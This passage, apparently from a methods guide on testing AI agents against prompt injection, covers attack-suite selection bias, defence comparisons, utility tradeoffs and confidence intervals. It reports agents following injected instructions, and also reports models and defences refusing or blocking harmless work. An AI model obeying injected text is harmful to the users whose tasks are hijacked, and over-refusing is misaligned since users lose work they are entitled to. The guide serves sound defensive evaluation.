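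Running the 50 attacks on A again reveals the mistake, because about 5% succeed this time too. The selected attacks were no stronger than the other 950 and had succeeded the first time by chance.

Real attacks differ in strength, so selecting those that succeeded usually favors stronger attacks as well as lucky ones. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* has probability *p* of entering the benchmark, so the selected attacks' average success rate on a rerun is the mean of *p*² divided by the mean of *p*, with both means taken across all candidates. If 100 of 1,000 attacks work half the time and the rest never work, the benchmark contains about 50 attacks, and about half of them succeed on a rerun.

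Rerunning A doesn't help when the agents have different weaknesses. In the last row below, the same 50 attacks always succeed against A, and 50 other attacks always succeed against B.

| The 1,000 attacks | A, original record | A, rerun | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work 5% of the time on both agents | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 work half the time on both, the rest never | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 always work on A, a different 50 on B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

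In all three rows, A and B are equally vulnerable to the full set of 1,000 attacks. To compare them fairly, the tester can use the full set or select attacks with a third agent that isn't part of the comparison. The tester can also collect attacks against A and B with equal effort and run each collection on the other agent. If the attacks that beat A often work on B but not the other way round, as happened with Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL in the 2026 competition, that is good evidence of a real difference in vulnerability.

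Many suites consist of attacks that people kept because they beat earlier models. Nobody selected them against the new model, so it would tend to score better than the earlier ones even if developers had made no progress. Anthropic's coding test may have this problem. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on what the Opus 5 card calls "a previous set of models" and then ran it on the latest ones. The attacker's success rate per attempt was 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, part of that gap comes from optimising the attacker against it.

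Anthropic acknowledges the same issue with the Gray Swan benchmark that it uses to compare companies. It labels the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro "not directly comparable", because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks. Choosing attacks that worked on several models makes the benchmark less likely to depend on the quirks of one, but those models are still at a disadvantage because the attacks were selected for working on them.

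The problem predates agent testing. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took ordinary language tests and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter.

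Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. An attack suite can accumulate mistakes in a similar way. If a tester built a benchmark from the 300 runs the judge flagged in the earlier example, about two-thirds of its attacks would be scoring errors, and almost any new agent would appear to resist it well. Testers should therefore rerun and hand-check each attack before adding it to a suite.

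### Different settings, harnesses and safeguards

A comparison between models can easily become a comparison between their settings. Claude models, for example, can run with or without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic gives these attempt-level rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards:

| Test | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
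| Browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |

Turning on thinking cut the rate by more than half in coding but raised it by about three-quarters in browsing, so a tester can't correct for a difference in settings afterwards. The setting also affects how much the next model seems to have improved. In coding, the rate for Opus 5 was about 1/13 of the rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking, and about 1/43 without it. When two companies' effort settings don't correspond, the tester can run each model at several settings and report all the results.

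The harness can matter as much as the model. *SafeHarness* (2026) ran the same two DeepSeek models under the same attacks in several harnesses, and the results for a single defence varied widely across harnesses. A claim about models should therefore rest on tests that run them all in the same harness. If each model comes with its own harness, the claim should be about the products, meaning each model together with its harness.

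Safeguards are harder to match because they can act differently depending on how the tester reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside evaluations of Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, a safety check could hand a task to the older Opus 4.8, and evaluators could tell only from a separate log entry. Through the API, the same check produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the hand-over. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and hand-overs. In an attack test, a refusal would count as resistance, but Opus 4.8 might obey the attacker, so the access route alone could change the pass rate.

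Published figures from different companies rarely match on all of these points. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Comparing one company's coding figure with another's connector figure is almost no help in judging which model is safer.

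### Old figures and weak baselines

Copying a baseline from an earlier report takes less work than running it again, but the baseline may have changed. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported a browser attack success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and thinking, citing Anthropic's card for the model. The July card, also based on 129 environments, gives 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with "auto mode". The most likely explanation is that the safeguards had changed. If so, anyone who compared a new model with the 0.5% figure would credit the new model with an improvement that Opus 4.8 had also received.

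The same defence can also perform very differently in another study. CaMeL protects an agent by keeping untrusted data away from the part that decides its actions. *APEX* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with a DeepSeek model, and the agent completed 74.88% of user tasks under attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) ran it with OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini on 40 newly generated office cases, and the agent completed 32.5%. A new defence that let an agent complete 60% of tasks could look much better or much worse than CaMeL, depending on which figure its developers cited.

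The APEX researchers avoided this by running all 13 competing defences themselves, with the same model, test cases and scoring. But a rerun can be unfair too, because the people running it may not get as much from a method as its inventors would. One competitor, TaskShield, had no public code, so the APEX researchers rebuilt it from its published description. In such cases it helps to reproduce one of the original results before using the rebuilt version as a baseline.

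Their results also show how a weak baseline flatters a defence. These are the rates on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.01% | 73.77% |
| Spotlighting | 0.16% | 86.96% |
| APEX | 0.00% | 80.29% |

On AgentDojo, APEX stopped every attack that had succeeded against the undefended agent, and it raised utility. But Spotlighting, a simple method from 2024 that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from instructions, let only one of 629 attacks through and completed more of the users' tasks than APEX did. These results alone would make it hard to justify the more complicated system. The case for APEX comes from other benchmarks, such as ASB-OPI, a set of attacks from Agent Security Bench, where 51.13% of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and none against APEX.

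A baseline can also leave no room for improvement. On the 40 original office cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, no attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o mini, so no defence could have shown a benefit. On the 40 new variants, 45% of attacks succeeded. Before spending money on a comparison, a tester should check that the undefended agent fails often enough for a defence to show a benefit.

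Averages can also mislead when they cover different cases. APEX used SCR-Bench, which combines individually harmless skills into harmful sequences. One of the benchmark's three parts didn't suit a defence called Progent, so Progent's overall attack success rate, 89.47%, covers only 551 of the 667 cases. On those 551 cases, the undefended agent's rate was 89.1%, a difference of only two cases. Its overall rate, on all 667, was 86.21%, so comparing the overall rates can give the impression that Progent made the agent easier to attack.

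### Reductions without rates

A safeguard that cuts successful attacks by 90% could lower the attack success rate from 50% to 5%, or from 0.5% to 0.05%. If an attacker sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes, the first reduction prevents about 450 successful attacks and the second prevents four or five.

Ratios also depend on the number of attempts. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely to be successfully attacked as Opus 5, and gave the rates as 20.0% and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For a single attempt, the rates were 3.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 15. Expressed as pass rates, the 15-attempt results are 98% for Opus 5 and 80% for Sol, a ratio of only about 1.2. All three ratios are correct, but readers need the underlying rates to interpret them.

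When successes are rare, a ratio can make one extra success look meaningful. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking off succeeded 0.39% of the time without safeguards (11 of 2,800 attempts) and 0.43% of the time with its injection checks turned on (12 of 2,800). The ratio makes attacks look 9% more successful with the checks on, but Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

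### Resistance beside utility

Real agents sometimes come close to refusing everything. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested a layer of outside checks on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of AgentHarm's harmful tasks succeeded, with or without the checks. But the model on its own also refused 77.8% of the benchmark's harmless tasks, so its perfect result on the harmful ones hardly distinguishes it from an agent that refuses everything.

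A defence can have the same effect. *APEX* reports that a defence called ClawGuard cut both the attack success rate and the share of completed user tasks from 100% to 6.48% in the largest part of SCR-Bench.

APEX is one defence that can raise utility. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted effects, with rules about where the details of each may come from. If Marta asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the list would allow one payment, with the amount taken from that invoice. Each time the agent then tries to change something or send something out, APEX checks the action against the list. It also plants decoy values in untrusted content, in places that legitimate work has no reason to use, so an action that contains a decoy must have drawn on information it shouldn't have. When APEX blocks an action, it either tries to repair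 the action or starts a fresh agent that finishes the user's task without the text that carried the attack.

The researchers compared it with the undefended agent on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, APEX | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 73.77% | 80.29% | 17.01% | 0.00% |
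| ASB-OPI | 71.23% | 85.05% | 59.80% | 0.00% |
| MCPTox | 41.25% | 75.52% | 36.20% | 0.00% |
| MSB | 90.60% | 96.39% | 48.71% | 0.00% |
| SkillInject | 83.33% | 78.89% | 28.89% | 0.56% |
| SCR-Bench | 91.45% | 99.85% | 86.21% | 0.00% |

Utility under attack was higher with APEX on five of the six. The researchers attribute this to blocks that keep the agent on the user's task, which it often abandons when it follows an injected instruction. Removing the agent's ability to recover after a block lowered task completion on ASB-OPI from 85.05% to 62.20%, below the undefended agent's rate, though still no attack succeeded.

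SkillInject is the exception because APEX blocked legitimate work there. The agent failed to complete 38 of the 180 user tasks, and in 36 of those cases APEX wrongly rejected an action. Every helper program in this benchmark counts as able to affect the outside world, so one ordinary task has to pass several checks.

Utility under attack doesn't show whether a defence makes an agent worse when nobody is attacking. APEX completed slightly fewer attack-free tasks than the undefended agent on three of the five benchmarks that include them, and slightly more on the other two. On AgentDojo, it completed two fewer out of 97. The model that runs the defence also affects the result. When GLM-5.2 ran it instead of DeepSeek, utility under attack fell below the undefended agent's on AgentDojo as well as SkillInject. APEX also makes extra model calls, and a buyer should know what they cost.

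Other defences give up much more work for their protection. *The Devil is in the Context* gives these results for GPT-4o mini on the 40 new office cases, converted here from percentages to counts:

| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 28 |
| PromptArmor | 5 | 30 |
| CaMeL | 2 | 13 |

CaMeL ranks first if defenses are compared only by attack success rate. It stopped three more attacks than PromptArmor but left 17 more tasks unfinished. A difference of three cases out of 40 could be due to chance, but the difference in unfinished tasks is too large to explain by chance.

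How much utility a user should give up for security depends on how often attacks occur. On AgentDojo, a defence called Tool Filter cut the attack success rate from 17.01% to 0.16%, but it also cut the completion rate on attack-free tasks from 88.66% to 21.65%. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack and the benchmark resembles real use. In 100,000 tasks, Tool Filter would prevent about 17 successful attacks and leave about 67,000 more tasks undone, or roughly 4,000 for each attack prevented. A bank might still accept that for large transfers, but someone using an agent for everyday tasks would probably turn the defence off.

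Some papers combine the two measures into one score. APEX subtracts the attack success rate from the share of tasks completed under attack, so an agent that refuses everything gets no credit. But this score treats an uncompleted task and a successful attack as equally bad. In the part of SCR-Bench where the agent with ClawGuard completed only 6.48% of tasks, 6.48% of attacks also succeeded, so it scores 0. The undefended agent completed every task and obeyed every attack, so it also scores 0, even though it let all 401 attacks succeed and the agent with ClawGuard let only 26. A report that uses such a score should print both rates beside it so that readers can see the difference.

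### A fair comparison

Suppose the company that makes Marta's assistant wants to show that a new filter protects it. The tester prepares two copies that differ only in the filter, with the same model version, effort setting, harness and permissions. The tester runs both copies through every scenario, with the same emails and number of attempts. The emails come from a collection that nobody selected for its success against either copy, and a few scenarios use the plain request for the rota. The tester also runs each user task on both copies without an attack.

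The tester should alternate runs between the copies over the same days. If the tester runs the old version in March and the new one in June, the model's provider may have updated its own safeguards in between. One judge scores all the runs without knowing which copy produced them, and the tester counts the invalid runs for each copy.

An attacker who adapts will write different emails for each copy, so the attacks can't be identical, but the tester can still equalise the attacker's starting knowledge, number of rewrites and feedback. *APEX* did this by optimising attacks separately against each defence, with the same limits and on the same cases. Utility still matters, because an adaptive attack can appear weaker when the defence rejects more of the agent's work. On one benchmark, the attack success rate against a filter called StackOne fell from 23.11% to 12.26% when the attacks adapted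 to it, but StackOne also rejected more of the agent's work, and task completion fell from 77.83% to 32.08%.

Both copies face the same scenarios, so the tester can compare their results on each one. Scenarios that both copies pass or both fail give no evidence about the filter. The tester learns from scenarios that only the old copy failed, which the filter fixed, and from those that only the new copy failed, where the filter may have caused the failure.

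*Enmo Safety* shows why a report should include both counts. The combined rate of harmful or hijacked responses was 1.8% both without the outside checks and with their final version, even though the checks fixed three failures and introduced two. Those five changes are too few to establish a difference in either direction, but comparing the results item by item also shows which kinds of requests to examine. Requests for unlicensed professional advice framed as fiction never succeeded against the model alone, but succeeded 13.3% of the time with the checks in place.

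## How much uncertainty a result carries

A tester who runs the same test twice on the same agent will usually get two different pass rates, and new scenarios would change the rate again. Before interpreting a gap between an agent and its baseline, the tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### What a confidence interval covers

If testers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for variation that the calculation treats as random. It does not account for judge errors, attacks that nobody wrote for the test, or later changes in attackers' methods.

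The uncertainty in a result depends on whether the result describes only the scenarios tested or similar scenarios too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two. NIST's announcement of the guidance, *New Report*, explains that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In an attack test, benchmark accuracy corresponds to how often attacks would succeed if the tester reran the same scenarios forever. Generalized accuracy corresponds to how often they would succeed in new scenarios of the same kind, and its interval is wider because the choice of scenarios adds uncertainty.

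A developer who reruns a fixed suite after every update, to see whether anything got worse, needs to know the uncertainty for those scenarios alone. A buyer needs to know how far the result could vary on new scenarios, since nobody will attack the buyer with the tester's exact ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide from Anthropic, addresses the buyer's kind of uncertainty and treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". That assumption fits most attack suites poorly, because people invented their scenarios. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests defences against social engineering, warns that its intervals describe variation across the scenario families its researchers constructed and do not guarantee the same results in deployment.

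### Rates near 0% and 100%

The textbook interval for a rate *p̂* observed in *n* independent runs is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this approach for tests with many questions. Attack tests often have few scenarios and success rates close to zero, where the formula is unreliable. If no attack succeeds, *p̂* is 0 and the interval has no width, so the test appears to prove that the agent is invulnerable. With one, two or three successes, the lower end of the interval falls below zero in any test of 14 or more runs.

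A large test can still produce an interval that includes impossible negative success rates. The two successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 give an interval from −0.03% to 0.17%, even before adjusting for repeated attempts at the same scenario.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. They simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true rates. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the formula works better across that range than it would in an attack test. With a true rate of 2% and 100 runs, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of such tests end without a single success.

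The Wilson interval repairs the formula with a small change. The textbook version estimates the spread from the observed rate, which is why the spread vanishes at zero. Wilson's version takes each candidate true rate *p*, works out the spread that *p* itself would produce, and keeps *p* if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The ends of the interval are the two solutions of

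(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*, with *z* = 1.96

Solving for *p* gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a 2.5% probability. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would have that probability. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

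The invented suite of 80 scenarios from earlier shows the difference. These are the intervals for the share of scenarios that broke at least once in five attempts:

| Category | Broken | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Email | 4 of 24 | 1.8% to 31.6% | 6.7% to 35.9% | 4.7% to 37.4% |
| Browsing | 7 of 16 | 19.4% to 68.1% | 23.1% to 66.8% | 19.8% to 70.1% |

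Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that treats every true rate as equally likely before updating on the results. Standard statistics software can calculate either in a line or two of code. On a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions and a score of 65%, Miller's method gives nearly the same answer as theirs. For attack tests, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, but neither the title nor the text of their paper gives a safe threshold. When the rate is near 0%, the number of successes is a better guide than the number of runs.

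### The upper bound after zero successes

As with repeated attempts at one scenario, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a large *p* would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

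| Independent attempts, none successful | 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |

This is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on that side, and its upper limit is roughly 3.7/*n*. This is why the upper limit for 0 of 40 is 8.8% in the earlier table and 7.2% here. A report should state which of the two it uses.

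VentureBeat reported that attackers broke none of 129 browser environments in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on and extended thinking off. The 95% upper bound on the break rate is 2.3%, so the result is compatible with about one in 43 similar environments breaking under the same attack.

Opus 5 in auto mode also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Dividing 3 by the 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23%, a tenth of the bound based on the number of scenarios. This lower bound assumes that the tenth attempt in a scenario provides as much information about new scenarios as a first attempt in a new one would.

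### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Suppose Marta's assistant ignores the instruction in the fake delivery notice. Running the same scenario nine more times shows how consistently it ignores that email, but reveals little about how it would treat a poisoned calendar invitation.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, *ρ* (the Greek letter rho). It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios, with the rest coming from chance within each scenario. If every scenario either always breaks or never does, *ρ* is 1 and repeat runs add nothing. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable, *ρ* is 0 and every run counts in full. With *m* runs per scenario, the variance of the overall rate is larger than the independent-runs formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

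design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Suppose a tester makes 10 runs in each of 60 scenarios and 5% of the runs succeed. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives a margin of ±1.7 points. If *ρ*, the correlation between runs in the same scenario, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The margin is then √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large, which is ±4.1 points. The 600 runs give as much information about new scenarios as 600 / 5.5, or about 109, independent runs.

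For a rate of 5% and a sample size of 109, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 10.8%. This is better than the normal approximation's 5% ± 4.1 percentage points, which is less accurate when the rate is so close to zero.

With *ρ* still at 0.5, the same formula shows what different ways of spending runs would buy:

| Design | Runs | Equivalent independent runs | Margin at a 5% rate |
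|---|---|---|---|
| 60 scenarios, 10 runs each | 600 | 109 | ±4.1 points |
| 60 scenarios, 100 runs each | 6,000 | 119 | ±3.9 points |
| 120 scenarios, 5 runs each | 600 | 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 600 scenarios, 1 run each | 600 | 600 | ±1.7 points |

Running the same scenarios ten times as often barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 600 runs over twice as many scenarios cuts it by a quarter. Writing a new scenario costs more than repeating a run, so the cheapest design depends on both costs. Measuring at-least-once rates also requires repeat runs.

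If the result describes only these 60 scenarios, the margin is about ±1.2 points, because differences between scenarios don't add uncertainty. The independent-runs formula gives ±1.7, which is therefore too wide for NIST's benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for its generalized accuracy.

A value of 0.5 for *ρ* is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from tests of ability, and attack tests may differ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and factual accuracy. In the computer-use test where one scenario produced all 15 successes against Opus 5, *ρ* is only about 0.07, because most attempts failed even in that scenario. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is still about 15, and the margin around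 the 0.54% rate grows from ±0.27 to ±1.05 percentage points.

When every scenario has the same number of runs, the tester can calculate the standard error without estimating *ρ*, by taking the standard deviation of the scenarios' success rates and dividing it by the square root of the number of scenarios. Miller gives a more general formula for groups of unequal size. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

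Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the agent under test. Repeated runs can average out variation within a scenario, but lowering the temperature may only turn it into variation between scenarios, which more runs of the same scenarios don't reduce.

Scenarios can themselves belong to larger groups. AgentDojo's original 629 cases share 27 attacker goals, so an agent that falls for one goal may do so in dozens of cases. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, avoids treating its queries as independent because its cases come from families with shared meanings. Attempts by the same person also form a group. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's safety tests, lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 competition participants, of which 2.8% succeeded. The independent-runs formula would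 give that rate a margin of about a hundredth of a percentage point. But only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, so the rate depends heavily on who took part.

Attempts by an adaptive attacker are the most strongly dependent, because each one builds on the last. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget. If an attacker rewrites an email 50 times before giving up, that counts as one failed trial, and the zero-success bound uses *n* = 1.

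### When to resample whole scenarios

The formulas above suit a plain average over equal groups. For an at-least-once rate over *k* attempts, a weighted average of categories or a suite with uneven numbers of runs, it is often easier to use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test:

1. Draw 60 scenarios at random from the 60 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
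2. Keep every run that belongs to each drawn scenario, and calculate the rate exactly as in the real analysis.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

The tester must draw whole scenarios, because drawing individual runs would bring back the assumption that runs are independent. If scenarios come in families, the tester draws families, as *Beyond Detection* does with its 20 families. *PACE* (2026), which introduces a defence for tool-using agents, resamples whole episodes when the actions within them are related, and whole tasks when several attacks share a task.

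Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, as one or the other often is in agent tests. A stronger objection is that bootstrap intervals on small samples were too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, much as textbook intervals were. An interval from 20 families is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

The bootstrap also fails completely when no attacks succeed. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured how much more often attacks succeed when an agent carries a long history than when it starts fresh. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the increase was 35.1 points, with an interval from 30.6 to 39.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had no successful attacks in either condition, so every resample gave a difference of zero. The paper prints "Degenerate" instead of an interval, which is less misleading than ±0. In such cases, the tester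 can use the upper bound 3/*n* for each condition, where *n* is the number of independent scenarios.

A statistical model is the other option. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried on grouped questions, including Miller's correction for grouping, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate produced intervals of the right width at every sample size. NIST demonstrates a related model, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions. Such models usually assume that the scenarios' vulnerabilities follow a bell curve on a suitable scale. A suite in which most scenarios never break and a few break often may not fit that assumption, so a tester should check the fit before accepting the narrower interval.

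### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

Comparing two agents scenario by scenario usually narrows the confidence interval for the difference between their pass rates, because it removes the variation from scenarios that are easy or hard for both. If the two sets of results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this comparison halves the variance of the difference.

Suppose the test of the new filter for Marta's assistant covers 60 scenarios, with one attempt in each. The old copy fails in 16 and the new one in 9.

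| | New copy resists | New copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old copy resists** | 43 | 1 |
| **Old copy fails** | 8 | 8 |

The difference is 7 of the 60 scenarios, or 11.7 points. Treating the two copies as separate samples gives an interval from −2.7 to 26.0 points, which includes zero, so the filter may have no effect. The paired calculation takes the difference on each scenario (1, 0 or −1) and finds the standard error of their mean. Its interval runs from 2.2 to 21.1 points, entirely above zero, which favours the filter.

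With so few changes, an exact test is safer than either interval. McNemar's test uses only the nine scenarios where the copies differ. If the filter had no effect, each of the nine would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be 20 in 512, or 3.9%. If only five scenarios differed, even five changes in the same direction would have a 6.3% chance of arising by luck, so a result below the usual 5% threshold needs at least six.

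If each scenario is run several times, the tester can compare the two copies' success rates within each scenario, or bootstrap by resampling whole scenarios, keeping both copies' runs of each scenario together.

Comparing every pair of models on a leaderboard creates many chances for a false positive. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so even if all 22 were equally vulnerable, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about a dozen "significant" differences on average. Holm's correction limits the chance of making any false claim. The tester sorts the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by 231, the next with 5% divided by 230, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of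 claims that are false. *PACE* specifies Holm's correction for its comparisons, while *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg for its main tests and labels the remaining analyses exploratory.

Holm's method suits a few claims that a purchase or a launch depends on, while Benjamini–Hochberg is better for finding differences worth a closer look. Evaluators who decide beforehand to compare only one model with one baseline don't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

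### How many attempts a comparison needs

Before running a test, the tester can calculate whether it is large enough to detect a difference that matters. For two agents with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and separate samples, the number of independent attempts per agent is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a test of this size would detect the difference four times out of five. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per agent.

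| Rates to tell apart | Independent attempts per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

Each row compares two agents, one with twice the risk of the other, and this difference gets harder to detect as agents get safer. Repeated runs raise the number of attempts needed. With ten runs per scenario and *ρ* at 0.5, the 1,140 attempts become about 6,270, in 627 scenarios. Even with unlimited runs per scenario, the comparison would still need 570 scenarios. Pairing lowers these figures, by half if the correlation is 0.5 as above. Even then, a suite of 14, 40 or 129 scenarios can't reliably distinguish a 2% agent from a 4% one if the claim is about new scenarios.

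More scenarios can't remove every kind of uncertainty either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks of agents' abilities and asked how well each one's ranking would hold up under new conditions. They score reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For models, it is roughly

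*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/tasks + *V*(model × harness)/harnesses + *V*(rest)/(tasks × harnesses)]

Each *V* is a variance. *V*(model × harness), for instance, measures how much the gain from a particular harness varies between models. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by the number of tasks. If *V*(model × harness) equals *V*(model) and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

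Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the model reliabilities by at most 0.10. The same arithmetic applies to attack tests, although these particular figures don't, because the benchmarks measure ability. A vendor that tests ten models in one harness has measured how those models do in that harness, and a narrow interval doesn't show that the results would hold in another.

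### The top of the FrontierBreach leaderboard

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests attacks on agents doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It adds the attacks to tasks from GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks. The leaderboard ranks 22 models from the lowest attack success rate to the highest and gives each rate a 95% interval. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first at 2.4% ± 2.2, and Gemini 4 Argon is second at 4.3% ± 2.9.

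All 22 printed rates match whole numbers of successes in 210 runs, which indicates the size of the test. Carbon had five successes and Argon had nine, so first and second place differ by four. Even if all the runs were independent, the interval for the difference in rates would run from −1.5 to 5.3 percentage points, so the data don't show which model is safer. Distinguishing true rates of 2.4% and 4.3% would take about 1,400 independent runs per model.

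The leaderboard's intervals also seem to ignore repetition. A note says "k=5", which probably means five runs of each case, and 210 is five times 42. If the intervals allowed for repeated runs, models whose successes fell in the same few cases would have wider margins than models whose successes were scattered. Instead, every margin is about 5% wider than the independent-runs formula gives for 210 runs, whatever the model. That slight excess would cover a *ρ* of only about 0.03. With five runs per case and *ρ* at 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the margins should be about 1.7 times as wide as the independent-runs formula gives. (If the 210 are separate cases, each with a single verdict drawn from five runs, the published margins are about right.)

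The allowance for repetition changes which models Carbon can be said to beat:

| Model compared with Gemini 4 Carbon | Gap in points | Margin, independent runs | Margin, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 | ±3.4 | ±5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 | ±4.1 | ±7.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.6 | ±4.6 | ±7.9 |
| Meta's Muse Wonder | 12.9 | ±5.3 | ±9.1 |

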